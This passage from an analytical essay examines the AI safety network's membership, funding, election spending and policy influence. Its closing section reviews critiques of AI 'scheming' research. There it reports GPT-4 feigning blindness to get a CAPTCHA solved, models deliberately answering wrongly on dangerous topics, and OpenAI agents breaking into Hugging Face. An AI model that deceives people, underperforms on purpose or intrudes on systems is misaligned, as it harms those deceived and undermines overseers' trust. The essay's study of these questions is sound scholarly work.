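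The four cases prove little about how often reform helps such networks, because they aren't a random sample and reform didn't help in all of them. Even if they were a random sample and reform had helped in all four, one could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it helps in more than about 47 per cent of such networks, since 0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05.

The networks also asked for different things. The biologists at Asilomar restricted their own work, whereas many in the AI safety network want to restrict companies they don't control. The IPCC summarises a large published literature, while research on catastrophic risk from AI is newer and less settled. Pugwash had to keep two hostile governments talking, which gave it a better reason for secrecy than most networks have. The safest inference from the four cases is that technical skill did not make insiders any more likely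 to notice the questions outsiders cared about. In each case the insiders left one off their agenda: abolition, gene therapy, the value of a poor person's life or the consent of the Saami.

| Network | Membership | Main criticism | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | By invitation; nuclear powers ran the committee | Communist front; ignored abolition | Invited establishment figures; gave three of the committee's nine seats to other regions in 1962 | Better access to governments; deterrence remained the starting point |
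| Asilomar | About 150 people, nearly all scientists | Scientists policing themselves; narrow agenda | Cambridge's citizen board; public seats on the federal committee | Research continued; companies and gene therapy came under review |
| IPCC | Experts chosen from nominations; governments as members | Errors, conflicts of interest, too few authors from poor countries | 2010 review, disclosure rules, wider authorship | Stronger checks; governments can still cut the summaries |
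| Solar geoengineering | A few researchers and donors | "Geoclique"; no consent from those affected | Advisory committee; funding for researchers in poorer countries | SCoPEx ended; private companies continued |

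## How much the AI safety network has shaped policy

Historians judged Bilderberg's influence from its own archives, but the evidence for the AI safety network's influence comes from staff lists, grant announcements, campaign filings and a few leaks. These can be evidence that the network had access to officials, that officials adopted one of its ideas, or that a government made a decision it would not otherwise have made. The network's critics and admirers both tend to treat evidence of access as proof of the other two.

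### Fellows and researchers in Washington

The network's access to policymakers is easy to show. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs show Rounds's and Heinrich's fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. By 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House.

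The fellows' work there is harder to establish. An Open Philanthropy web page said they would help with "drafting legislation". But Young's spokesperson said his fellow had little involvement in AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The committee later hired that fellow full-time.

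The network's possible influence is easiest to trace in policy on computer chips. Many effective altruists want the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Horizon says that one of its fellows did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Banks may not have needed much persuading, because national security hawks wanted such controls for their own reasons. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill.

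RAND was closer to the people making decisions. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and Jeff Alstott, who circulated the private licensing proposal in 2023, had worked there with him. The usual defence of expert networks is that experts only advise and officials decide, which is a harder distinction to maintain when the experts are advising their recent colleagues. In October 2023 Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action that he expected the following week. He had reason to flatter his staff, but he was speaking privately, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month.

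Alstott also testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that it reinforced a fear he already had. The next spring he and three other senators proposed a framework for guarding against extreme risks from AI. Congress enacted neither that framework nor the licensing plan that Senator Blumenthal had promoted with Senator Josh Hawley. There is good evidence that the network had access to Congress and some evidence that senators adopted its ideas, but hardly any that those ideas changed the law.

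### Advisers in London

The network had more influence in Britain. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that promised light regulation and no new regulator. In April the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". By June he was in charge of a government taskforce on advanced models, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a global summit on AI safety. The taskforce's advisers included Paul Christiano, and its partners included the Center for AI Safety and the group that became METR. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and had earlier helped run the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of Oxford's effective altruism circles. Bordelon wrote that autumn that researchers affiliated with effective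 altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

People from the network had more than access. They ran part of the government's response and could choose which dangers its staff tested for. An institute led by specialists in discrimination or labour law would presumably have tested for different ones. It is less clear that the network caused Sunak to change course. In May he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and he also wanted Britain to lead the world at something in AI. "Dominate" also overstates the advisers' power. The institute tested models with the companies' cooperation and could not block a release, and Sunak's government passed no law allowing it to do so.

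### What the money adds up to

Estimates of the network's funding vary widely, partly because people count different things. In 2025 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work David Sacks used, put the total at more than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the donors on her list included Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who was later convicted of fraud. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a total of $2.879 billion.

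Weiss-Blatt's map reaches a total of $2.879 billion by combining past grants with transfers of capital and projections of future giving. Nobody has spent that much on AI safety advocacy. Suppose a donor puts $300 million into a foundation, which grants $50 million of it to a think tank and expects to grant another $100 million later. The three amounts add up to $450 million, but the donor has given only $300 million and the think tank has received only $50 million. Such a total gives some idea of how much money the network might be able to draw on, but it doesn't measure how much has been spent on policy work so far.

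The main funder's own figures are firmer, but they cover much more than AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 per cent from the year before. That total includes grants for global health, farm animals and scientific research. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had now committed $4.5 billion over three years to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Critics who cite Coefficient Giving's whole budget as money for AI safety are therefore mostly counting grants for other causes.

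Policy influence costs much less than malaria control. Open Philanthropy started Horizon with about $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny founded, received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. That $97 million was almost all of CSET's funding and paid for a large staff of specialists when Congress had very few.

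When Alstott of RAND testified to senators on long-term AI risks in September 2023, the other witnesses included CSET's director, Dewey Murdick. Open Philanthropy had given large grants to both of these respected institutions. CSET says that it has complete independence in its research and recommendations, and some of its researchers have stressed present harms. Even so, the shared funder made agreement between the two witnesses weaker evidence. The grants clearly paid for expertise and a presence in Washington, but no grant record shows that they changed a vote.

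### The 2026 elections

Until recently the network mostly tried to inform politicians, but in 2026 some of its members also tried to influence who was elected. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties by October. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) put contributions from AI developers, executives and investors at over $180 million. These figures suggest that the industry had nearly four times as much money.

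That comparison is misleading. It sets what safety groups and donors spent against what industry donors gave, some of which the recipients never used. The Campaign Legal Center also counts Anthropic as part of the industry, reasonably, since it develops and sells AI. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The two totals may therefore count some of the same money twice, once when Anthropic gave it and again when a group it supports spent it.

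The spending that super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission gives a different impression. Gage reports that by 6 November, groups favouring light regulation had spent $27.9 million and groups favouring stronger rules had spent $44.4 million. The AI safety network doesn't account for all of the $44.4 million, which includes spending by the Guardrails Alliance, backed by teachers' unions as well as AI workers, and Tomorrow Together, whose founders come from Democratic campaigns. Gage calls these groups populists because they care more about who controls AI than about whether it might escape control.

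| Group | Main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered; its wins came mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
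| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so defeating Bores did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposed regulation.

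In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, which makes it very hard to tell what anyone's money achieved. Public First's candidates did about as well as their parties, as one would expect if its spending had made no difference. The populists' record of eleven defeats out of eleven is also less impressive than it looks, because it counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted, who is on both groups' lists, twice, and nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, the Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is the most interesting case because the swing to his party can't explain his defeat. Leading the Future's wins are hard to interpret too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how industry groups raise their success rates by giving modest sums to candidates who are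 almost certain to win.

People who would gain from claiming victory have been fairly careful about doing so. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* for the Center for AI Safety, which has lobbied for regulation, but they say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results and that more voters named other issues as important.

Campaign money may matter more because it makes politicians less afraid of well-funded opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency fund manager active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after watching Leading the Future raise money. He worried that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten politicians into silence, as he thought the crypto industry had done in 2024. By October the threat had faded. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew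 a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the group had reported no new donations for the quarter.

If candidates do feel freer to support regulation, the network's donors deserve some of the credit, as do the OpenAI employees and the voters. Campaign spending needs a different justification from expert advice, because a senator can ignore a RAND paper without political risk but can't do the same with $15 million of advertising for an opponent.

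### A number that became law

The network's best claim to have changed policy concerns an apparently dull detail, the use of training compute to decide which AI models the law should cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while a model learns. For a typical language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would therefore take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26.

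Regulators like to set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training because a company can calculate it before training begins, and because this spares small developers, who can't afford so much computing. But the measure is crude, because better methods let companies reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can come to miss dangerous models. It can also catch harmless ones if computing gets cheap enough.

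Several people proposed a compute threshold in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, though he preferred to use a model's capabilities. In July, 24 researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed ways to regulate the most capable models and discussed training compute as a first filter. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and some co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

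Biden's order came that October. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting it and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. Politico reported in December that RAND had helped to draft the order, including these reporting requirements. It also reported that Matheny had said security officials were already worried about catastrophic risk and had asked RAND for analysis. So the network seems to have helped officials act on a concern they already had.

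| Measure | Compute threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25, above which the law presumes a "systemic risk" | Duties for new models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
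| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Newsom signed it |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Governor Hochul signed it |

This is good evidence that governments adopted an idea from the network. The same unusual number appears in one American measure after another, which suggests that later drafters copied earlier ones, whereas a general interest in safety could have come from anywhere. The evidence that the network changed decisions is weaker. Altman had also suggested a compute threshold, and the leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks. Biden would probably still have asked them to report something without the network.

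The threshold also had a more open history than Alstott's licensing proposal. *Frontier AI Regulation* was public, so anyone could criticise it. In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote it, argued that compute thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Legislators who copied the number later could have known its weaknesses.

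### SB 1047 and other defeats

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. The big AI companies opposed the bill, as did prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

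Newsom's stated reason was the bill's threshold. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. Critics suspected that the companies' lobbying had mattered more. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26, so it is hard to believe that the number was his main objection.

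SB 53 left out most of what the companies had disliked. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistle-blowers, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The network got a weaker law, which supporters of SB 1047 could fairly call a defeat. But because outsiders, including an opponent, had examined the subject in public, SB 53 has a better claim to legitimacy than a law that only the network's experts had shaped. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won Pelosi's old seat in Congress in 2026 with Public First's support.

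The network has lost more often in Washington. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By the 2026 election, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced models. The main bill before it was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects stronger legislation in early 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower limits on state laws. He reasons that Democrats with 56 Senate seats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. His forecast seems optimistic, since Trump would also have to sign the bill. Hashim also edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. But he doesn't credit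 the network with creating this opportunity, and he thinks AI did not decide most people's votes.

Meanwhile the Trump administration has taken up some of the network's concerns while attacking the network. In October 2026 Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. According to Hashim and Irwin, it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". It put Emil Michael, one of the Pentagon officials who had attacked effective altruism, in charge of setting up an incident-reporting system. Either the network's ideas have spread to people who dislike it, or events have led those people to the same worries independently.

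### Why governments paid attention

The timing suggests that events influenced policy more than the network did. By 2022 the network already had rich donors, researchers, conferences and contacts in government, but few heads of government talked about AI causing a catastrophe. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Biden had signed his executive order on AI and 28 countries had met at Bletchley. The network's money and contacts had not been enough to produce such action before people could see what the technology could do.

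Governments reacted to the same technology with very different ideas of safety, which events alone don't explain. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, mainly over privacy. That October, the same month as Biden's order, Chinese authorities issued a draft standard on the safety of generative AI. Under the draft, according to Matsakis, companies would have to check 4,000 samples from every source of training data and reject a source if more than 5 per cent contained "illegal and negative information". The comparison isn't clean, because China would have wanted to control political content whatever American philanthropists did. But it suggests that a government's response depended on which experts and concerns it already had at hand, and in Washington and London many of the experts came from the AI safety network.

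Another explanation is the influence of company leaders. A prime minister is more likely to listen to the head of OpenAI than to a researcher at a nonprofit, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". But the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, organised the statement. The network therefore exerted its influence partly through the leaders' warnings, and an estimate that excluded everything the leaders caused would be too low.

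In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing him. If the claim is even roughly true, the network's largest effect may have been to help start the companies it now wants governments to restrain. Counting fellows or grants would not measure that effect.

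Of the possible explanations, public worry has the least to do with the network. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and voters went against the centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People objected mainly to the centres' likely effects on their towns and bills, a subject on which the network had spent very little effort. Politicians who now want to look tough on AI are responding at least partly to those voters, though the network may get some of the laws it wants as a result.

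The evidence suggests that the network had more influence on how governments responded to their worries about AI than on whether they worried at all. This is agenda-setting in Haas and Schattschneider's sense, and it was strongest in 2023, when officials were in a hurry and had few other detailed proposals to choose from. Governments would probably have adopted some kind of reporting rule anyway, but without the network there is little reason to think that the law in California and New York would now depend on whether a model took 10^26 operations to train.

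## Whether narrow membership distorts the agenda

Governments that took ideas from the AI safety network took them from a fairly small group of people. That doesn't show that the group's narrowness skewed the ideas, though critics often conclude that it must have. A small group of similar people can be right, as the first chemists to warn about the ozone layer were. There is good evidence that the network is narrow, though some of the best-known figures overstate this. The evidence of distortion is thinner, and most of it concerns questions the network rarely asks.

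### What a survey of effective altruists can show

Nobody has taken a census of the AI safety network, so critics often use figures for effective altruism instead. In the movement's 2024 survey, 68.8 per cent of respondents were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left. Many had attended top universities. The median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014.

These figures are a poor guide to who works on AI safety. Many effective altruists work on or give to other causes, such as malaria and farm animal welfare. Research, which could be in any field, was the most common career strategy in the survey, but only 18.5 per cent of respondents chose it. Many AI safety staff at companies, universities and government institutes presumably don't consider themselves effective altruists and would not have answered the survey.

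The survey may not even describe effective altruists well, because answering it is voluntary, and about 40 per cent fewer people did so in 2024 than in 2022. *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, put the left-leaning share at 76.6 per cent and the right-leaning share at 2.9 per cent. The left-leaning share's later drop to 70 per cent might mean that the movement attracted more centrists, or that people on the left quit or stopped answering.

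Even an accurate count of men and women wouldn't show whether their numbers affect the agenda. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) found that people's engagement with the movement best predicted their priorities. Highly engaged respondents gave more weight to AI risk and animal welfare, and less engaged ones to climate change, global health and poverty. Women and non-binary people rated climate change, mental health and global poverty somewhat higher than men did, but these differences were small compared with those between more and less engaged respondents.

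This suggests that recruiting more women who were already keen effective altruists would change the movement's priorities very little. It is weaker evidence about women in general, because the survey reached only people the movement had already attracted. It also doesn't show that engagement changes anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI may become more engaged because the movement offers them jobs and colleagues.

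### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship gives more direct evidence about researchers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics, to sort the papers and their authors into the two fields, and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

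Chance alone would produce much of that figure. Of the authors with at least two papers, 1,233 had written only on safety and 1,003 only on ethics. If these 2,236 specialists had picked co-authors from each other at random, the share of collaborations within a camp would have been

(1,233² + 1,003²) / 2,236² ≈ 0.51

The camps are therefore clearly separate, but readers should compare 83 per cent with 51 per cent and not with zero.

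The 83.1 per cent figure also leaves out the largest group, the 2,328 authors who had written on both subjects. Safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 per cent of theirs with other ethics authors. For each collaboration between the two groups, there were therefore about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics. Collaborations within a group thus make up 4.91 of every 5.91, which gives 83.1 per cent without counting a third group.

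Roytburg and Miller seem, though, to have assigned at least some authors in the mixed group to one camp or the other, without explaining how. If they had dropped the whole group, the figure would have been 100 per cent. By their definition, a safety specialist has no paper with an ethics keyword and an ethics specialist has no paper with a safety keyword, so two such people could never have written a paper together. The figure expected by chance would still be close to half if the camps stayed roughly equal in size. But by their count, 51 per cent of the researchers who had published at least twice had worked on both subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the "schism" they describe.

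Roytburg and Miller also claim that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the links between the safety and ethics camps, but their detailed results give the figure for authors, not papers. They found that 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains joining safety authors to ethics authors ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so a few prolific people probably hold this network together whatever they write about.

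| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one camp | 83.1% | About 51% |
| Links between camps that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs joined by five steps or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Ethics researchers are insular too. An appendix to the 2025 version of *Mind the Gap!* shows that only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors. Ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other. Critics from the AI ethics community can fairly complain that safety researchers seldom work with them, but they seldom work with safety researchers either.

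The study measures two research fields more than it measures the AI safety network. Its safety keywords include robustness and explainability, which many engineers study without any interest in catastrophe, and it leaves out the forum posts and company reports where the network publishes much of its work. Any such count also depends on what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under that definition, most AI ethics research would count as AI safety, and Roytburg and Miller would have found a division within one field.

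Within AI safety, researchers at different kinds of institution seem fairly well connected. For *What holds AI safety together?*, PhD students at Columbia University mapped 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Chains of co-authorship linked over 95 per cent of the authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were much more central to the network because the companies' researchers worked more among themselves. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60 per cent of the quarter of authors who did most to connect others. Counting affiliations from papers probably explains part of that, since an author usually needs at least two papers to show two affiliations, and people with several papers connect more colleagues anyway.

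The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and asked readers to check the list. One commenter replied that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. He thought such programmes, which borrow mentors from other institutions, might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that this could be a problem. If their result holds, it is consistent with Roytburg and Miller's, because safety researchers could work across universities, companies and nonprofits and still rarely co-write papers with ethics specialists.

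### From narrowness to groupthink

Critics usually argue that narrow membership leads to error through groupthink, in which people who like and depend on each other stop questioning their shared beliefs. Transformer made this argument about AI safety in an article on the field's insularity. Many researchers and funders live close together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some socialise almost exclusively with each other. Access to the AI Alignment Forum, where many of them publish, depends on winning the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

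A simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each expert's estimate has variance σ² and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, the average of ten experts has a variance of 0.55σ², and the average of a thousand still has just over 0.5σ². The extra 990 experts hardly help because their errors are correlated with those of the first ten. Adding one equally skilled outsider with unrelated errors to the thousand could reduce the variance to about 0.33σ², if the group gave that person's estimate a third of the weight.

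Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety researchers, and a less skilled outsider would help less. The model also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and not to whether preventing one should come before preventing discrimination.

Transformer's main example of groupthink is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI system's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who had studied language models in universities complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods because they ignored mainstream academic work. Insularity explains this wasted effort well. It is harder to say whether the field as a whole was a poor choice,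 because many people can choose the same promising subject without any pressure to conform.

### How members learn what matters

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied how the community forms its beliefs. They examined web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums that debate the future of AI, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. By then, one community has influenced most of the important decisions in her career.

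Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that overlapping groups have merged into a single epistemic community that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The claim about producing knowledge seems too strong, since members have no agreed way to test claims of catastrophe.

A study of this kind can show how beliefs spread and why a young researcher might seldom meet a well-informed sceptic, but not that the beliefs are wrong. Medical schools also give students their reading, friends and careers, and most of what they teach about the body is true. The study also deliberately didn't examine other communities, such as AI ethics, in detail, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed.

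Prize competitions can also reward people for challenging what members already believe. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. Although the funder chose the winners itself, several of them argued that particular dangers were less likely than many in the network thought.

### What safety papers leave out

The best evidence of a skewed agenda comes from what safety researchers don't study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found that safety and ethics research share some concerns but differ greatly in method. Ethics papers often used participatory methods, which involve the people an AI system affects in designing or judging it, but safety papers almost never did. Safety papers also lacked methods for reducing bias and gave much less attention to AI's present effects on workers and the environment. Ethics papers had gaps too, and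 didn't look at monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer.

The two fields sometimes approach the same subject with different aims. Both want AI systems to be explainable, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people, such as a bank customer denied a loan by an algorithm, can hold somebody accountable after a system fails. Safety researchers want to understand the system well enough to stop it from failing. A government that heard only from safety researchers might fund tools for engineers without giving the customer a way to appeal the bank's decision.

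This comparison shows what each field writes about, but not why. It didn't examine who wrote the papers, so it can't show whether a more varied group would have chosen other topics. Specialisation could produce the same pattern without distorting anything, just as heart surgeons publish little about kidneys. The data are also limited, because one person labelled all the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the safety papers came partly from a list of 35 organisations that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had chosen.

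Specialisation becomes a problem when officials treat one speciality as the whole subject. Nuclear scientists, biologists, climate economists and geoengineering researchers each left out a question that outsiders cared about. In AI safety, the question most likely to be missing from the agenda is what the people affected by AI want from it, and the near-absence of participatory methods is fairly good evidence of that.

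The gap between safety and ethics research may be closing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to measure how similar the two sets of papers were in meaning, and found that they had become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more uniform. Even if the convergence is real, researchers can share topics without consulting anyone affected.

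### What insiders complain about

Many people in the field accept part of the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the community's mistakes, eight said it was too insular. Four thought its members didn't think enough for themselves, and some of those four worried about deference to a few leaders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people were deferring "when they don't even realize they're deferring". These numbers are minimums, since others might have agreed if asked directly.

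Seventeen interviews can't show how common a view is. The interviewer sought people with different opinions but could not get anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticised. But interviews are good for finding specific complaints, and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield made an especially useful one. She said that safety researchers often treat human values as a list of norms that everyone can agree on, because they don't consult social scientists. Social scientists tend to see norms as patterns that people create and change through how they treat each other. Her example was mask signs that stayed up after the rule had lapsed. Most people knew to ignore them, but might still have worn a mask in a hospital.

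If Hadfield is right, the absence of social scientists affected how researchers approached a technical question. A researcher who thinks of values as a list will try to write the list down or train an AI system to follow it. Hadfield was instead running experiments on whether AI systems could learn to work out a society's rules by observing it. Hadfield's criticism is more specific than the general charge of groupthink, and it gives a reason to invite social scientists in particular.

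The interviews also give some evidence against groupthink. Seven people at least partly accepted the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four didn't. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause. The interviewer had expected less disagreement, but had also looked for people with different opinions, which must have increased it. Everyone interviewed took existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews couldn't show how the field treats people who don't.

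### Scheming and the signing apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists believed that apes were learning human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University hoped for similar results from his own chimp, Nim Chimpsky. But when he systematically analysed recordings of Nim's signing, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but mostly repeated a request for an orange.

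*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming" risked repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The paper criticises studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper comparisons, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing the results too dramatically.

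Their examples are fairly damaging. In a famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind to persuade the worker to do it, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers instructed them to, which might just show that models follow instructions.

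Other studies gave a model two conflicting goals and reported that it sometimes pursued the more sinister one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also that another was better. If its choices varied just as much, the original result would be weak evidence of any wish to escape human control.

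They connect these faults to the network's membership. They write that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence soon, and who might therefore see evidence of what they feared. That is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish it. They chose which papers to discuss and didn't check whether outsiders' papers on similar subjects were any better. Anecdotes and weak comparisons are common in young fields, including some much larger ones.

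They also didn't argue that AI systems can't scheme. They wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously. The later break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a real event, not a story researchers made up, but it doesn't by itself show that the agents were hiding a goal of their own.

### The case for staying close

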